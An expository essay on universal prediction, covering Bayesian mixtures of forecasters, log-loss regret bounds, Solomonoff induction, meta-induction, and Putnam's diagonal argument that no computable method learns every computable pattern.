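# The set of all programs as a reference class for methods of reasoning

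## Programs, predictors and the dominance guarantee

Universal prediction, a subject on the border of philosophy and the theory of computation, is the study of what it would take to show that one way of reasoning does nearly as well as every other reasonable way, whatever happens. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can prove that the future will resemble the past, and so nobody can prove that learning from experience must work. A comparative guarantee is weaker. It says only that a method never falls far behind its rivals, even if all of them do badly. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of complexity, proposed methods of this kind, with roughly all computer programs as the rivals.

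Any such guarantee needs a task that all the methods share, a score, and a set of methods to compare against. Most of the difficulty is in choosing that set, since the task and the score are easy to specify.

### The prediction game

In the standard task, symbols appear one at a time, each of them 0 or 1. Before each symbol, a *predictor* uses the symbols so far to assign a probability to 0 and a probability to 1. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, starts with two simple examples. The indifferent rule always gives each symbol probability 1/2, so it never learns. Laplace's rule of succession gives the next symbol probability (n + 1)/(t + 2) of being 1 after t symbols, n of them 1s.

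Few real problems look like this at first. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues that any problem of inductive inference can be converted into this form, because decisions depend on what will happen next, and a model of the past matters only for its forecasts. Sterkenburg is more guarded, granting that data may arrive all at once and that the game leaves out a scientist's choice of experiments. But he thinks the game is general enough for results about the limits of prediction to be important.

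The score is the *log loss*, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that came, measured in bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/4 gives a loss of 2 bits. The loss is zero if the predictor gave the symbol probability 1 and infinite if it gave the symbol probability 0, so a careful predictor never assigns probability 0. Since adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, a predictor's total loss on a sequence x is −log₂ μ(x), where μ(x) is the product of the probabilities it gave to the successive symbols of x. This product is also a probability for x as a whole, so a predictor is essentially the same object as a probability distribution over sequences.

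The *regret* of one predictor relative to another is the first's total loss minus the second's on the same sequence. On 111, Laplace's rule gives the successive bits probabilities 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. Their product is 1/4, so its loss is 2 bits. The indifferent rule's loss is 3 bits, so the regret of Laplace's rule relative to it is −1. On 010, Laplace's rule gives probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, so its loss is about 3.6 bits and its regret is about 0.6.

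### The mixture and its price

Now take a whole *pool* of predictors μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, finite or endless, as long as one can number them. Give each a starting weight w(i) above zero, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. The *mixture* is the weighted average

ξ(x) = Σ w(i)μᵢ(x).

The mixture's probability for a 1 after x is ξ(x1) divided by ξ(x), where x1 is x with a 1 at the end. This is a weighted average of the pool members' own forecasts. After each symbol, one multiplies every member's weight by the probability it gave to that symbol, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. This shifts weight towards the members that have predicted well. The update is Bayes's rule, though one need not treat the weights as anybody's degrees of belief.

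The guarantee takes two lines. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term, and taking minus the logarithm turns the inequality round:

ξ(x) ≥ w(i)μᵢ(x)

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) − log₂ w(i)

The left side of the second line is the mixture's total loss, and the first term on the right is the total loss of method i. So the mixture's regret against method i is at most −log₂ w(i) on every sequence of any length. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) gives this proof. It makes no assumption about where x came from, so the bound holds whether x comes from coin tosses or from an adversary who reads each forecast before choosing the next symbol.

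If a member has a starting weight of 1/1024, the mixture's total loss is therefore at most 10 bits more than that member's. That difference is large over ten predictions but negligible over a million. Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, also stresses that this constant depends on the member and not on time. Nobody has to guess the best member beforehand. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), a machine-learning paper with the same derivation, applies the bound to whichever model turns out best in hindsight.

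The weights add up to at most 1, so at most 1,024 members can have a weight of 1/1,024 or more, which corresponds to a penalty of 10 bits or less. In an infinite pool, the penalties have no upper limit. The constant in the guarantee therefore depends on the rival, and no single constant covers every rival.

### Two meanings of dominance

One predictor *dominates* another if its regret against the other stays below some fixed number on every possible sequence. A mixture dominates every member of its pool. Decision theorists use the word in a stronger sense, where one option dominates another if it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in some.

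Under log loss, neither the mixture nor any other predictor can dominate a rival in the decision theorist's stronger sense. For any predictor, the probabilities of all sequences of a given length add up to 1. If it gives one of those sequences more probability than a rival does, it must give some other sequence less, and its loss on that other sequence is then greater than the rival's. Two predictors can, however, dominate each other up to a constant factor. For example, this happens when two rules disagree only about the first ten symbols and never give any symbol a probability of 0.

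If every member of the pool predicts badly, the mixture can predict badly too and still satisfy the guarantee. Sterkenburg separates *reliability*, which is success whatever the world does, from *optimality*, which is doing about as well as any other method whatever the world does. Reliability without restrictions is impossible because, as Hume wrote, it "implies no contradiction, that the course of nature may change".

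The philosopher Hans Reichenbach anticipated the idea of optimality in the 1930s. He compared someone who makes predictions to a blind man lost in the mountains, feeling for a path with his stick. The man cannot know that the path leads out, but if there is a way out, this is how he will find it. Reichenbach's own rule, which projects observed frequencies into the future, was too weak to succeed whenever success is possible. In the sequence of one 0, two 1s, four 0s, eight 1s and so on, the frequency of 1s never settles, yet the sequence is easy to continue. A mixture comes closer to what Reichenbach wanted because it follows whichever methods have worked. However, its guarantee covers only the running total of losses. Sterkenburg points out that it would be too much to claim that the mixture's forecasts converge on the right symbols whenever some member's forecasts do.

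### Programs as the set of rivals

A mixture over two weather forecasters is only guaranteed to predict nearly as well as those two. For a mixture to predict nearly as well as every reasonable method, it must include them all, which requires an exact definition of a method.

In the 1930s, logicians worked out an exact definition of a mechanical procedure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, a procedure is *effective*, or mechanical, if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, it reaches its result in finitely many steps, and a person with pencil and paper could carry it out without any insight. In 1936 Alan Turing replaced this informal notion with an exact one, the *Turing machine*, which works along a paper tape one square at a time. At each step it reads a symbol, then uses that symbol and its current internal state to look up in a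 finite table what to write, which way to move, and which state to enter next. A program is such a table. Turing also described a *universal machine*, which takes the description of any other Turing machine as part of its input and then does what that machine would do, much as an ordinary computer runs software.

The original *Church–Turing thesis*, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church reached independently, holds that every effective procedure is a program in this sense. Copeland and Shagrir (2019) review the case for it in *The Church-Turing Thesis*. Several quite different definitions of computability from 1936 turned out to cover exactly the same functions, and nobody has found a counterexample since. Turing regarded all such arguments as "appeals to intuition". Copeland and Shagrir agree that these arguments fall short of a mathematical proof but consider them more than sufficient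 to establish the thesis.

Programs can also be numbered, as the mixture requires. A program is a finite text in a finite alphabet, so a machine can list every program by writing out all texts in order of length, alphabetically within each length, and keeping those that obey the rules of the programming language. Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that the real numbers cannot be numbered, and it follows that infinite sequences of 0s and 1s cannot be either. Most sequences, and most predictors, therefore correspond to no program.

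Many programs on the list never produce an answer, and it can be hard to tell which. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, describe a program that prints one more digit whenever it finds another pair of twin primes (primes two apart). Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such pairs, or therefore whether the program will keep printing digits forever.

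The *halting problem* is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program ever stops. No program can do this. If one could, someone could use it to write a program q that takes a program p as input, checks whether p halts when given its own text, and does the opposite, looping for ever if p would halt and halting if p would not. Given its own text, q would then halt if and only if it does not halt, which is a contradiction. Textbooks usually credit this proof to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu find neither the proof nor the problem there, since Turing designed his machines to run for ever. Stephen Kleene gave the argument in 1952 and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958, though Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

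A predictor has to produce a forecast every time, so the natural pool holds only the programs that always finish. No program can list exactly those. Suppose a program could list all the always-finishing programs that turn whole numbers into whole numbers, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Define g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. We can compute g(n) by running the list as far as its nth entry, running that entry on n, and adding 1. This always finishes, so g should be on the list. But g differs from each fₙ at n, so it can't be on the list. A proof of this form is called a *diagonal argument*. It doesn't apply to the list of all programs, because there the computation of fₙ(n) may never finish, and then g(n) has no value either.

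The predictors that always finish can still be numbered in the mathematical sense, so a mixture over them exists and has the guarantee, but no program supplies the numbering. Solomonoff, and later the mathematician Leonid Levin, got around this by also including programs that don't always finish.

A natural choice is to give a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ. If no program is the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most 1. The weighted mixture's extra loss relative to a method is then at most the length of the method's shortest program. This length is the method's *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, defined for any object as the number of bits in the shortest program that describes it on a given universal machine. A million zeros have a short description, but a million coin tosses almost certainly do not, because there are too few short programs: fewer than one in a thousand sequences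 of a given length has a description more than 10 bits shorter than itself. No program computes K for every input, since it would have to determine which of the shorter candidates run forever.

K depends on the choice of universal machine. By the *invariance theorem*, changing the machine alters K by at most a constant, roughly the length of the program that one machine uses to imitate the other. Sterkenburg warns against relying too much on this. For two fixed machines, the difference per symbol approaches zero as the sequence grows, but for a given sequence, one can choose two machines to make the difference arbitrarily large.

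### The physical thesis

The original Church–Turing thesis concerns what a clerk can do with pencil and paper, but the name is often also used for the much stronger claim that nature is computable. Copeland and Shagrir distinguish three versions of this claim. The modest version says that a Turing machine can compute every function that a physical computing device computes. The bold version says that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any degree of accuracy. The super-bold version extends to every physical aspect of a system's behaviour, including questions about its whole future, such as whether the solar system is stable. An endless source of truly random digits would refute the super-bold version. Copeland and Shagrir know of no evidence that it fails in the actual universe, but they think it premature to assert that it holds.

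Reliability and optimality require different assumptions. If the pool contains all computable predictors and a computable process generates the sequence, possibly with an element of chance, then the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Applying this result to the actual world requires assuming that nature is computable. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". Optimality requires only that the rival predictors be programs, which is far easier to defend.

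Even optimality requires slightly more than the original thesis, which covers only procedures that someone could write down as instructions. During the 2010 football World Cup, many people followed the forecasts of Paul, an octopus who picked the winner of each match by moving to one of two marked food containers. Sterkenburg asks whether Paul is a computable prediction method. Following Paul is a method of a sort, but nobody has instructions for producing his forecasts. One can stipulate that it does not count as a method. To count it as one and still maintain that every method is a program, one would need some version of the physical thesis that covers at least octopuses.

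## A small pool of forecasters: what the guarantee covers

Three forecasters predict a string of 0s and 1s. A gives probability 0.9 to a 1 in every round. B gives 0.5 to each symbol in every round. C expects the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, so it gives 0.9 to a 1 in odd rounds and 0.9 to a 0 in even rounds. The mixture starts with a weight of 1/3 on each.

Suppose the string is 1010... The mixture's first forecast is the plain average, about 0.77 for a 1. A 1 arrives, so the weights of A and C rise to 0.39 each and B's falls to 0.22. In the second round, the forecasts of A and C cancel out and the mixture gives exactly 0.5. A 0 then arrives, so C's weight rises to 0.70 and A's falls to 0.08. After four rounds, C holds 90% of the weight.

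C loses −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.152 bits, per round, for a total of 3.04 bits over 20 rounds. B loses 20 bits. A is right ten times and badly wrong ten times, and loses 34.7 bits. The mixture gives the whole string a probability of (0.9²⁰ + 0.5²⁰ + 0.09¹⁰)/3, about 0.0405, so it loses 4.63 bits. Its regret against C is therefore 1.58 bits, almost all of the log₂ 3 that the guarantee allows. It accumulates 1.44 of those bits in the first four rounds, while its weight is still shifting toward C.

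If a member is certain of the correct sequence, its starting weight w also limits how often the mixture can go wrong. In each round, the probability the mixture gives the correct symbol may fall short of 1. Hutter (2006) shows in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* that these shortfalls add up to at most the natural logarithm of 1/w. For w = 1/3 the limit is about 1.1. So if C gave probability 1 to its pattern, and the pattern held, the mixture could give the correct symbol a probability below 1/2 in at most two rounds in total.

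### An outsider

Now let the string be 110110... for 21 rounds, and let a fourth forecaster, D, give 0.9 to that pattern. D is not in the pool. These are the losses in bits on the two strings:

| | 1010..., 20 rounds | 110110..., 21 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 34.7 | 25.4 |
| B | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| C | 3.0 | 38.1 |
| Mixture of A, B and C | 4.6 | 22.5 |
| D (outside the pool) | 34.7 | 3.2 |

The guarantee holds, since the mixture's 22.5 bits are within 1.58 bits of the total for B, the best of the three. But B is only guessing, so the mixture ends up guessing too. D is already 19.3 bits ahead of the mixture, and the gap grows by about 0.85 bits a round, to roughly 850 bits after a thousand rounds.

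A weighted average is never larger than the largest value in it, so no choice of starting weights for A, B and C could give this string more probability than B does, or lose less than 21 bits. Adding D to the pool, with all four weights set to 1/4, reduces the loss on the second string to at most 5.2 bits and raises the loss on the first by only 0.4 bits.

### Constant regret requires containment

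Hutter calls dominance the most important property of a mixture and derives it from the fact that the mixture contains its members. The converse can be proved with a subtraction. Any predictor that stays within a fixed number of bits of D must contain D, even if it was not constructed as a mixture.

Let ξ be any predictor, however someone built it, and suppose that its regret against a predictor ν never exceeds b bits. In terms of probabilities, with c = 2^−b, this says

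ξ(x) ≥ cν(x) for every finite sequence x.

Take 0 < c < 1. (If c were 1, ξ and ν would have to be the same predictor, since the probabilities of all sequences of a given length add up to 1 for both.) Subtract ν's share and rescale what is left:

ρ(x) = (ξ(x) − cν(x)) / (1 − c).

This ρ is never negative, because of the inequality. It gives the empty sequence probability (1 − c)/(1 − c) = 1. And ρ(x0) + ρ(x1) = ρ(x), because ξ and ν both have this property and subtraction preserves it. So ρ is a probability measure, a consistent assignment of probabilities to sequences, and

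ξ = cν + (1 − c)ρ.

So ν was a component of ξ all along, with weight c. The forecasts of ξ are exactly those of someone who starts with weight c on ν and 1 − c on ρ and updates by Bayes's rule. For probability measures, then, dominating a method and containing it are the same thing. (The step fails for assignments that may lose probability along the way, where a method can dominate a whole pool without being a mixture over it.)

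The mixture can also contain a method that was not on the original list. Suppose a forecaster E, which is not in the pool of A, B and C, gives 0.9 to a 1 for the first ten rounds and 0.5 afterwards. E can gain at most 8.5 bits over B in those ten rounds and nothing later, so the mixture's regret against E stays below 10.1 bits. By the argument above, E is therefore a component of the mixture, with a weight of roughly 1 in 1,070. D is not a component at any weight, because its lead has no limit.

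A predictor with constant regret against every reasonable method must therefore contain every reasonable method. Some sets of methods are too large for that, such as the set of coins of every bias. For each number θ between 0 and 1, let one forecaster give probability θ to a 1 in every round. By the law of large numbers, the coin with bias θ almost surely produces a sequence in which the proportion of 1s tends to θ. A predictor that contains this coin with weight c must give the set of all such sequences a probability of at least c. The sets for different biases do not overlap, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and at most 1/c biases can have a weight of c or more. This means that only countably many biases (as many as one could number 1, 2, 3 and so on) can have positive weight. There are uncountably many biases, so no predictor has constant regret against all of them.

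### What a weaker standard allows

One can still ask for less. Suppose the total regret may grow, so long as the regret per round shrinks to nothing.

For the coins, Laplace's rule meets this standard. Hutter spreads the starting weight evenly over all biases, replaces the sum in the mixture with an integral, and gets a probability of n₁!n₀!/(n + 1)! for any sequence with n₁ 1s and n₀ 0s among its n symbols. This formula gives the same forecasts as Laplace's rule. When exactly half of the symbols are 1s, the best coin in hindsight is the fair one, and the regret of Laplace's rule against it is 3.0 bits after 100 rounds, 6.3 after 10,000 and 9.6 after a million. Every hundredfold increase in rounds adds only about 3.3 bits, half of log₂ 100, so the regret per round falls from 0.03 bits after 100 rounds to about 0.00001 after a million.

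Hutter explains the half as follows. After n observations, one can estimate a coin's bias to an accuracy of about 1/√n. Coins within that distance of the true one predict nearly as well as it does, and together they hold a share of the starting weight proportional to 1/√n. The mixture's regret is in effect the negative logarithm of that share, and −log₂(1/√n) is half of log₂ n. For a family with d adjustable numbers, the regret is d times as large. Hutter's bound holds for the expected regret and needs some smoothness. On a sequence of nothing but 1s, Laplace's rule does worse, losing log₂(n + 1) bits, the whole logarithm. Hutter relates that Laplace believed the sun had risen on 1,826,213 days. Laplace's rule loses 20.8 bits on that record, and the loss grows with each sunrise. A mixture with a weight of 1/1,024 on the coin that always gives 1 never loses more than 10 bits on such a sequence.

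The mixture does not need the integral either. It can include only the coins whose bias is a fraction, such as 1/2 or 7/10, each with a positive weight. The bias 1/√2, about 0.7071, is then missing, but 0.7 is included, and on any sequence the coin with bias 0.7 loses at most 0.015 bits a round more than the missing coin. The mixture's total regret against the coin with bias 0.7 is at most a constant, so its long-run regret per round against the missing coin is at most 0.015 bits. The coin with bias 0.707 lowers that limit to about 0.0002 bits, and closer fractions make it as small as one likes. A countable pool can therefore replace an uncountable one if only the average regret per round matters.

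Coins form a family in which nearby biases give nearby forecasts, but Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, showed that the conclusion doesn't need this structure. The result covers any set of probability measures, provided that one of them, not known in advance, generates the data. A predictor's score is its long-run expected regret per round against the true measure, in the worst case over the set. Some mixture of countably many members of the set does as well on this score as any predictor can, including predictors that are not mixtures. Moreover, for any predictor there is such a mixture that does at least as well on every member of the set.

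The theorem guarantees the best attainable score, which need not be zero. For example, take the set of all fixed sequences of 0s and 1s, where each member is certain of one sequence. Any sequence can occur, so no forecaster can guarantee a loss below 1 bit a round, which is B's score. A countable mixture can match this in the long run. For each length n, take the 2ⁿ sequences that consist of some beginning of n symbols followed by 0s forever, and divide among them equally a total weight proportional to 1/n². The mixture then gives every beginning of length n a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ times something proportional to 1/n². Its loss over n rounds is therefore at most about n + 2 log₂ n bits, or 1 bit a round in the long run. Ryabko's general proof works similarly. There are only finitely many sequences of each length, so finitely many members of the set suffice for each length, and collecting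 them over all lengths still gives a countable list. The hard part is showing that few enough members suffice at each length to keep the weights from becoming too small.

All this assumes that the data come from a member of the set. If they may come from elsewhere, the predictor is compared with whichever member does best on the actual source. Ryabko reports from his earlier work that, for some sets, a predictor exists that has no regret per round against any member, whatever the source, while every mixture over the set has a regret per round that stays well above zero. Such a set must be uncountable, because the ordinary mixture over a countable set already has constant regret. Under the stricter standard of constant regret, this gap between mixtures and other predictors cannot arise, since any predictor that meets the standard against a member contains that member. Ryabko advises choosing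 a set large enough to include the process that generates the data, even if the guarantee is worse.

### Meta-induction

The mixture of forecasters belongs to a wider theory that computer scientists call *prediction with expert advice*. The "experts" can be anything that issues forecasts, and the theory makes no assumption about where the outcomes come from. It also allows scores other than log loss, and the choice of score affects what can be guaranteed.

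With yes-or-no guesses, no fixed rule for combining experts can guarantee doing nearly as well as the best expert. Suppose one expert always says 0 and another always says 1. An adversary who knows the rule can make it wrong in every round, yet one of the two experts must be right at least half the time. A method that forecasts probabilities can avoid this problem by hedging. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, explains that the results rest on convexity: the loss of an averaged forecast is no greater than the average of the losses. For convex losses between 0 and 1, a method combining K experts can keep its regret per round after n rounds to √(ln K / n), up to a constant factor. With a thousand experts and ten thousand rounds, √(ln K / n) is about 0.026. For certain losses, including log loss, the regret per round shrinks like (ln K)/n, so the total regret stays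 below a constant.

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has built a justification of induction on these theorems. He starts from Hume's argument, which he restates in *Metainduction* (2020), a set of lecture slides. The naive reply to Hume, that induction has worked so far, uses induction again, this time on methods instead of events. Schurz calls this *meta-induction*, and calls ordinary induction on events *object-induction*. He justifies meta-induction with a mathematical proof instead of a third level of induction, which avoids an infinite regress.

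Schurz starts from the theorem that a meta-inductivist, who weights the available methods by their track records, does about as well in the long run as the best of them, whatever happens. He then observes that object-induction has so far predicted better than its rivals. Since meta-induction favours whatever has done best, it now favours object-induction. Reichenbach had come close to this argument. When critics objected that a clairvoyant might succeed in a world without stable frequencies, he answered that his own rule would also apply to the clairvoyant's record, and would project the high rate of success forward. But he used one rule for both events and other methods, and never made the idea precise, whereas Schurz keeps the two levels separate.

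Sterkenburg thinks the argument largely succeeds, with two qualifications. First, he argues that the second step has content only if one identifies object-induction with scientific method as a whole and then makes a very strong empirical claim about its success. Second, the argument supports following science only for now. If science's record fell behind, the meta-inductivist would switch to another method, so the argument cannot justify following science as a standing policy. Both points seem right, but the second is less damaging than it sounds, because the argument still provides a reason for the next prediction and can be applied again after it.

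### Which pool?

Schurz's theorem covers a finite pool of *accessible* methods, those whose forecasts and track records the meta-inductivist can see. Leaving out a method whose forecasts nobody can see loses little, because nobody could have followed it. The accessibility condition also admits methods that a restriction to programs might exclude. Paul the octopus may have no program, but he made his choices publicly before the matches, and one could turn them into probabilities and give him a weight. The proof of the regret bound uses only the numbers a member announces, regardless of how it produces them.

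The accessible pool changes because people think of new methods. In a sequel to his first paper, *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction: The Pool of Strategies*, Sterkenburg (2019) objected that Schurz needs a guarantee that still holds when new methods join the pool. For example, if the outsider D turns up after 21 rounds of 110110..., a guarantee relative to A, B and C doesn't cover D, and a meta-inductivist who sticks to the old pool will go on guessing while D predicts nearly perfectly.

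To repair the guarantee for a single newcomer, we can multiply the existing weights by three quarters and give D the remaining quarter. From that round on, the mixture's regret against D is at most 2 bits, by the same two-line proof as before. This does not recover the 19.3 bits already lost, but nobody could have followed D before someone thought of it. It is less clear that the guarantee still holds when newcomers keep arriving.

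Schurz replied in *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022), which also answers a similar objection by Eckhart Arnold. It extends the theorem to pools that grow without limit, provided that the number of methods grows less than exponentially with time. This condition comes from the formula √(ln K / n). If K grows like n², the expression still shrinks to zero, but if K doubles every round, ln K grows as fast as n and the expression never shrinks. A better technique would not help in general, because 2ⁿ methods are enough to cover every possible sequence of n binary symbols. Some method in such a pool will always have a perfect record, and no predictor can always keep up with it.

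A second extension covers sequences of methods. Schurz applies it to Nelson Goodman's puzzle that a rule that changes at some future date fits today's evidence as well as one that does not change. A third extension covers infinite pools if the number of *predictive equivalence classes* (groups of methods that predict alike) grows less than linearly with time.

This is a good answer for the pool that Schurz has in mind, because people do not propose credible forecasting methods at an exponential rate. But it does not work for the pool of all programs. For every list of n predictions there is a program that makes exactly those predictions, so after n rounds of yes-or-no guesses the programs fall into 2ⁿ groups, one of which always has a perfect record. A method that competes with all programs therefore needs a different kind of guarantee. Schurz's meta-inductivist keeps up with whichever method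 is best so far, whereas a mixture over an infinite pool only keeps within a separate constant of each member. In exchange, the mixture includes from the first round every newcomer that could be written as a program.

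## Putnam's argument that no computable method matches them all

In 1963, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam published a proof that no computable method of prediction can learn every computable pattern. He was attacking Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic and did not have mixtures over all programs in mind, but whether a program could calculate such a mixture's forecasts depends on his argument.

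### Carnap's inductive logic

Carnap was one of the logical empiricists, philosophers who wanted to make the logic of science exact. Ordinary logic covers the case where evidence entails a hypothesis. The fact that every raven seen so far had two wings doesn't entail that the next one will, but it seems to support that prediction to some extent. Carnap wanted to express this extent as a number, the *degree of confirmation*, which he identified with the degree of belief a perfectly rational person would have in the hypothesis given that evidence.

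Carnap worked with simple formal languages in which a complete description lists which properties each individual has. A measure function m gives every complete description a positive probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. The degree to which evidence e confirms a hypothesis h is then m(e and h) divided by m(e). Sterkenburg explains that with a single property and individuals in a fixed order, a description becomes a string of 0s and 1s. Carnap's formula is then the same as the rule for turning a mixture's probabilities for whole sequences into forecasts.

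Carnap chose m by appealing to symmetry between logically similar cases. One measure he favoured gives every possible number of 1s the same probability and divides that probability equally among the arrangements with that many 1s. This yields Laplace's rule of succession.

Carnap believed that in many cases a machine could calculate how strongly given evidence confirms a given hypothesis, though he did not think a machine could invent scientific theories.

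### Putnam's two conditions

In *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic*, Putnam (1963) argued that no definition of degree of confirmation could do what a reasonably good judge of evidence does without one. He set two conditions for an adequate definition.

Putnam required that, for any computable sequence of symbols, the probability the method assigns to the correct next symbol must eventually rise above 0.5 and stay there. He reasoned that scientists would sooner or later notice any computable pattern, so a method that faithfully reconstructs their reasoning must detect it too.

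The method must also be computable, since otherwise it would be "of no use to anybody". Putnam required only computability in principle, with unlimited time and memory. In a radio talk the same year, he called a method that would meet both conditions the "cleverest possible" learning machine, and said his proof showed that none could exist.

### The diagonal argument

Later authors simplified the proof. Let p be any computable predictor, and build a sequence against it as follows.

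1. Calculate the probability that p gives to a 1 in the first round. If it is at most 0.5, make the first symbol 1. Otherwise make it 0.
2. Give p that symbol, calculate its forecast for the second round, and choose the second symbol by the same rule.
3. Continue in this way for ever.

The predictor p gives every symbol in the sequence a probability of at most 0.5, so it loses at least 1 bit in every round. The sequence is computable, because a program can produce it by running p on the symbols so far and choosing such a symbol each time. A rival predictor can do the same computation to find the next symbol, give it probability 1, and lose nothing. The regret of p against this rival is therefore at least 1,000 bits after 1,000 rounds, and it grows without limit. The predictor p also fails Putnam's first condition, because the probability it gives to the correct symbol never rises above 0.5.

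The construction is easy to carry out by hand for Laplace's rule. The rule starts at 1/2, so the first symbol is 1. It then gives 2/3 to another 1, so the second symbol is 0. The forecast returns to 1/2, so the third symbol is 1. The resulting sequence is 101010..., on which the rule loses about 1,005 bits in 1,000 rounds. The pattern is simple, but the rule's forecast depends only on the counts of the symbols and does not depend on their order.

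A cleverer predictor would learn 1010... but fail on another sequence. The proof assumes only that a program can calculate p's forecasts. Past success does not prevent the failure, because the construction can begin after any finite record. The rival is hardly more complicated than p, because its program is p plus a few lines.

(If the probabilities are not fractions, a program may be unable to tell whether one of them is exactly 0.5. It can instead use approximations that become finer in each round, which reduce the guaranteed regret by less than 3 bits in total.)

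Putnam's own construction, set out in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg 2018), is more roundabout but assumes less. It feeds the method 0s until the method's probability for another 0 exceeds 0.5, then inserts a single 1, and repeats these steps. If the probability at some stage never exceeds 0.5, the method has failed to learn a sequence that ends in 0s for ever. If it always exceeds 0.5 eventually, infinitely many 1s are inserted, and each adds more than 1 bit to the method's loss. The regret may grow slowly, because the runs of 0s between the 1s may be long. But the construction only requires that a program can find a moment at which the forecast is above 0.5, even if no program can calculate the forecast exactly.

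### The mixture over all computable predictors

Suppose that a program could calculate the forecasts of the mixture over all computable predictors. The diagonal sequence against this mixture would then be computable, so the pool would include a predictor that assigns probability 1 to every term of the sequence. Suppose its starting weight is 1/1,024. By round 11, the mixture would have lost at least 11 bits and this predictor would have lost none. But the mixture's regret against a predictor with this weight is at most 10 bits, which is a contradiction. Any other positive weight leads to the same contradiction in some round.

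The mixture dominates every computable predictor, so it cannot itself be computable. Sterkenburg notes that Solomonoff had already observed the mixture's uncomputability in 1964.

The list of members makes the mixture uncomputable. Suppose a program could list all the computable predictors as p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, and give them weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. To find the mixture's probability for a sequence to within a millionth, it would be enough to run the first 20 predictors, since the remaining weights add up to less than a millionth. Every step would finish, so the mixture would be computable. Since it is not, this is a second proof that no program can list exactly the predictors that always finish.

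The same reasoning applies to any list that a program can produce. The mixture over such a list is computable, so it has a diagonal sequence that no predictor on the list learns. Every computable mixture therefore leaves out some computable pattern. Solomonoff and Levin tried to avoid this limit by including programs that may never finish. Whether a mixture can still serve as an ideal when it is outside its own pool is a separate question.

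### Expected loss

Putnam's argument gives one bad sequence for each predictor. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows in an appendix that no computable predictor can stay within a constant of the mixture even on average, where rare bad sequences would count for little.

Suppose that the data come from a mixture that gives positive weight to every computable sequence. Let w be the weight of the sequence that defeats a given computable predictor. After H rounds, the predictor's expected total loss exceeds the mixture's by at least

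wH log₂(8/5) − 1 bits.

The 8/5 appears because Suwandi's construction estimates each forecast only to within 1/8. The predictor may therefore give the chosen symbol a probability of up to 5/8, so it loses at least log₂(8/5), or about 0.68, bits in each round instead of at least 1. The factor w appears because this sequence occurs with probability w.

With w = 1/1,024, the bound is negative for roughly the first 1,500 rounds and reaches about 660 bits after a million rounds. A longer program may have a diagonal sequence with a much smaller weight, and the bound then takes far longer to become positive. So the result rules out a permanent guarantee but allows very good performance for a long time.

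Suwandi also points out that the result does not rule out predictors built for a fixed number H of rounds. There are only finitely many sequences of length H, so some program contains a table of the mixture's probabilities for all of them, to any desired accuracy. But no single program can produce an accurate table for every H.

### Carnap's replies

Carnap answered Putnam in the same volume as the essay. He objected that his published systems did not place individuals in any order, so Putnam's difficulties did not arise for them. This is true but does not help him much. As Sterkenburg observes, Carnap had acknowledged elsewhere that a theory of confirmation must take order into account, and planned to develop a language that did.

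In a more substantial reply, Carnap was willing to consider only *laws of finite span*, where the chance of the next symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. This excludes one of Putnam's examples, a sequence with a 1 at every prime-numbered position and 0s elsewhere. Carnap said that no physicist would seriously consider such a law, but Putnam insisted that existing scientific methods could establish it.

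The restriction avoids the diagonal argument. A program can list the laws of finite span whose probabilities are fractions, so the mixture over them is computable. Its diagonal sequence obeys no law of finite span. But Putnam seems right about the example. Someone who had seen 1s at the first thousand primes and nowhere else would confidently expect another at the next prime, position 7,927. Laplace's rule gives a 1 there a probability of about 13%. Physicists may never need the prime-number law, but a method that could not learn it from a thousand instances would be a poor model of how people reason.

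Carnap also agreed with Putnam that science cannot do without theories, and concluded that inductive logic needed a richer language to express them. A richer language would not escape the proof, which applies to any computable method of forecasting from past symbols, whatever language is used to define it. Carnap's 1950 book offers a better defence. In it he denied that degree of confirmation is computable in general, because inductive logic includes deductive logic, and no program can decide every question of deductive logic in a sufficiently rich language. He expected it to be computable only for restricted classes of cases. Sterkenburg concludes that it is not entirely fair to read Carnap as seeking a universal prediction method, though much of Carnap's writing invites that reading. Putnam's proof rules out a universal learning machine, but Carnap could still pursue a computable logic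 for restricted cases or a general one that no machine can run.

### Extending the method when someone proposes a new pattern

Putnam thought that a different kind of method could satisfy both of his conditions. In the *hypothetico-deductive method*, people propose hypotheses over time, and the method predicts with the earliest proposal that fits all the data so far. If someone eventually proposes the true hypothesis, only finitely many others will have come before it. Each of these either makes a wrong prediction and is dropped or keeps predicting correctly, so from some point on all the method's predictions are correct. Its rules are simple enough for any computer to follow.

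The method avoids the diagonal argument because its forecasts depend on the proposals as well as the observed symbols. Putnam considered this a virtue because it gives theories the role they have in science. He accepted that if a computable method relies on the observations alone, "some law will elude the method altogether".

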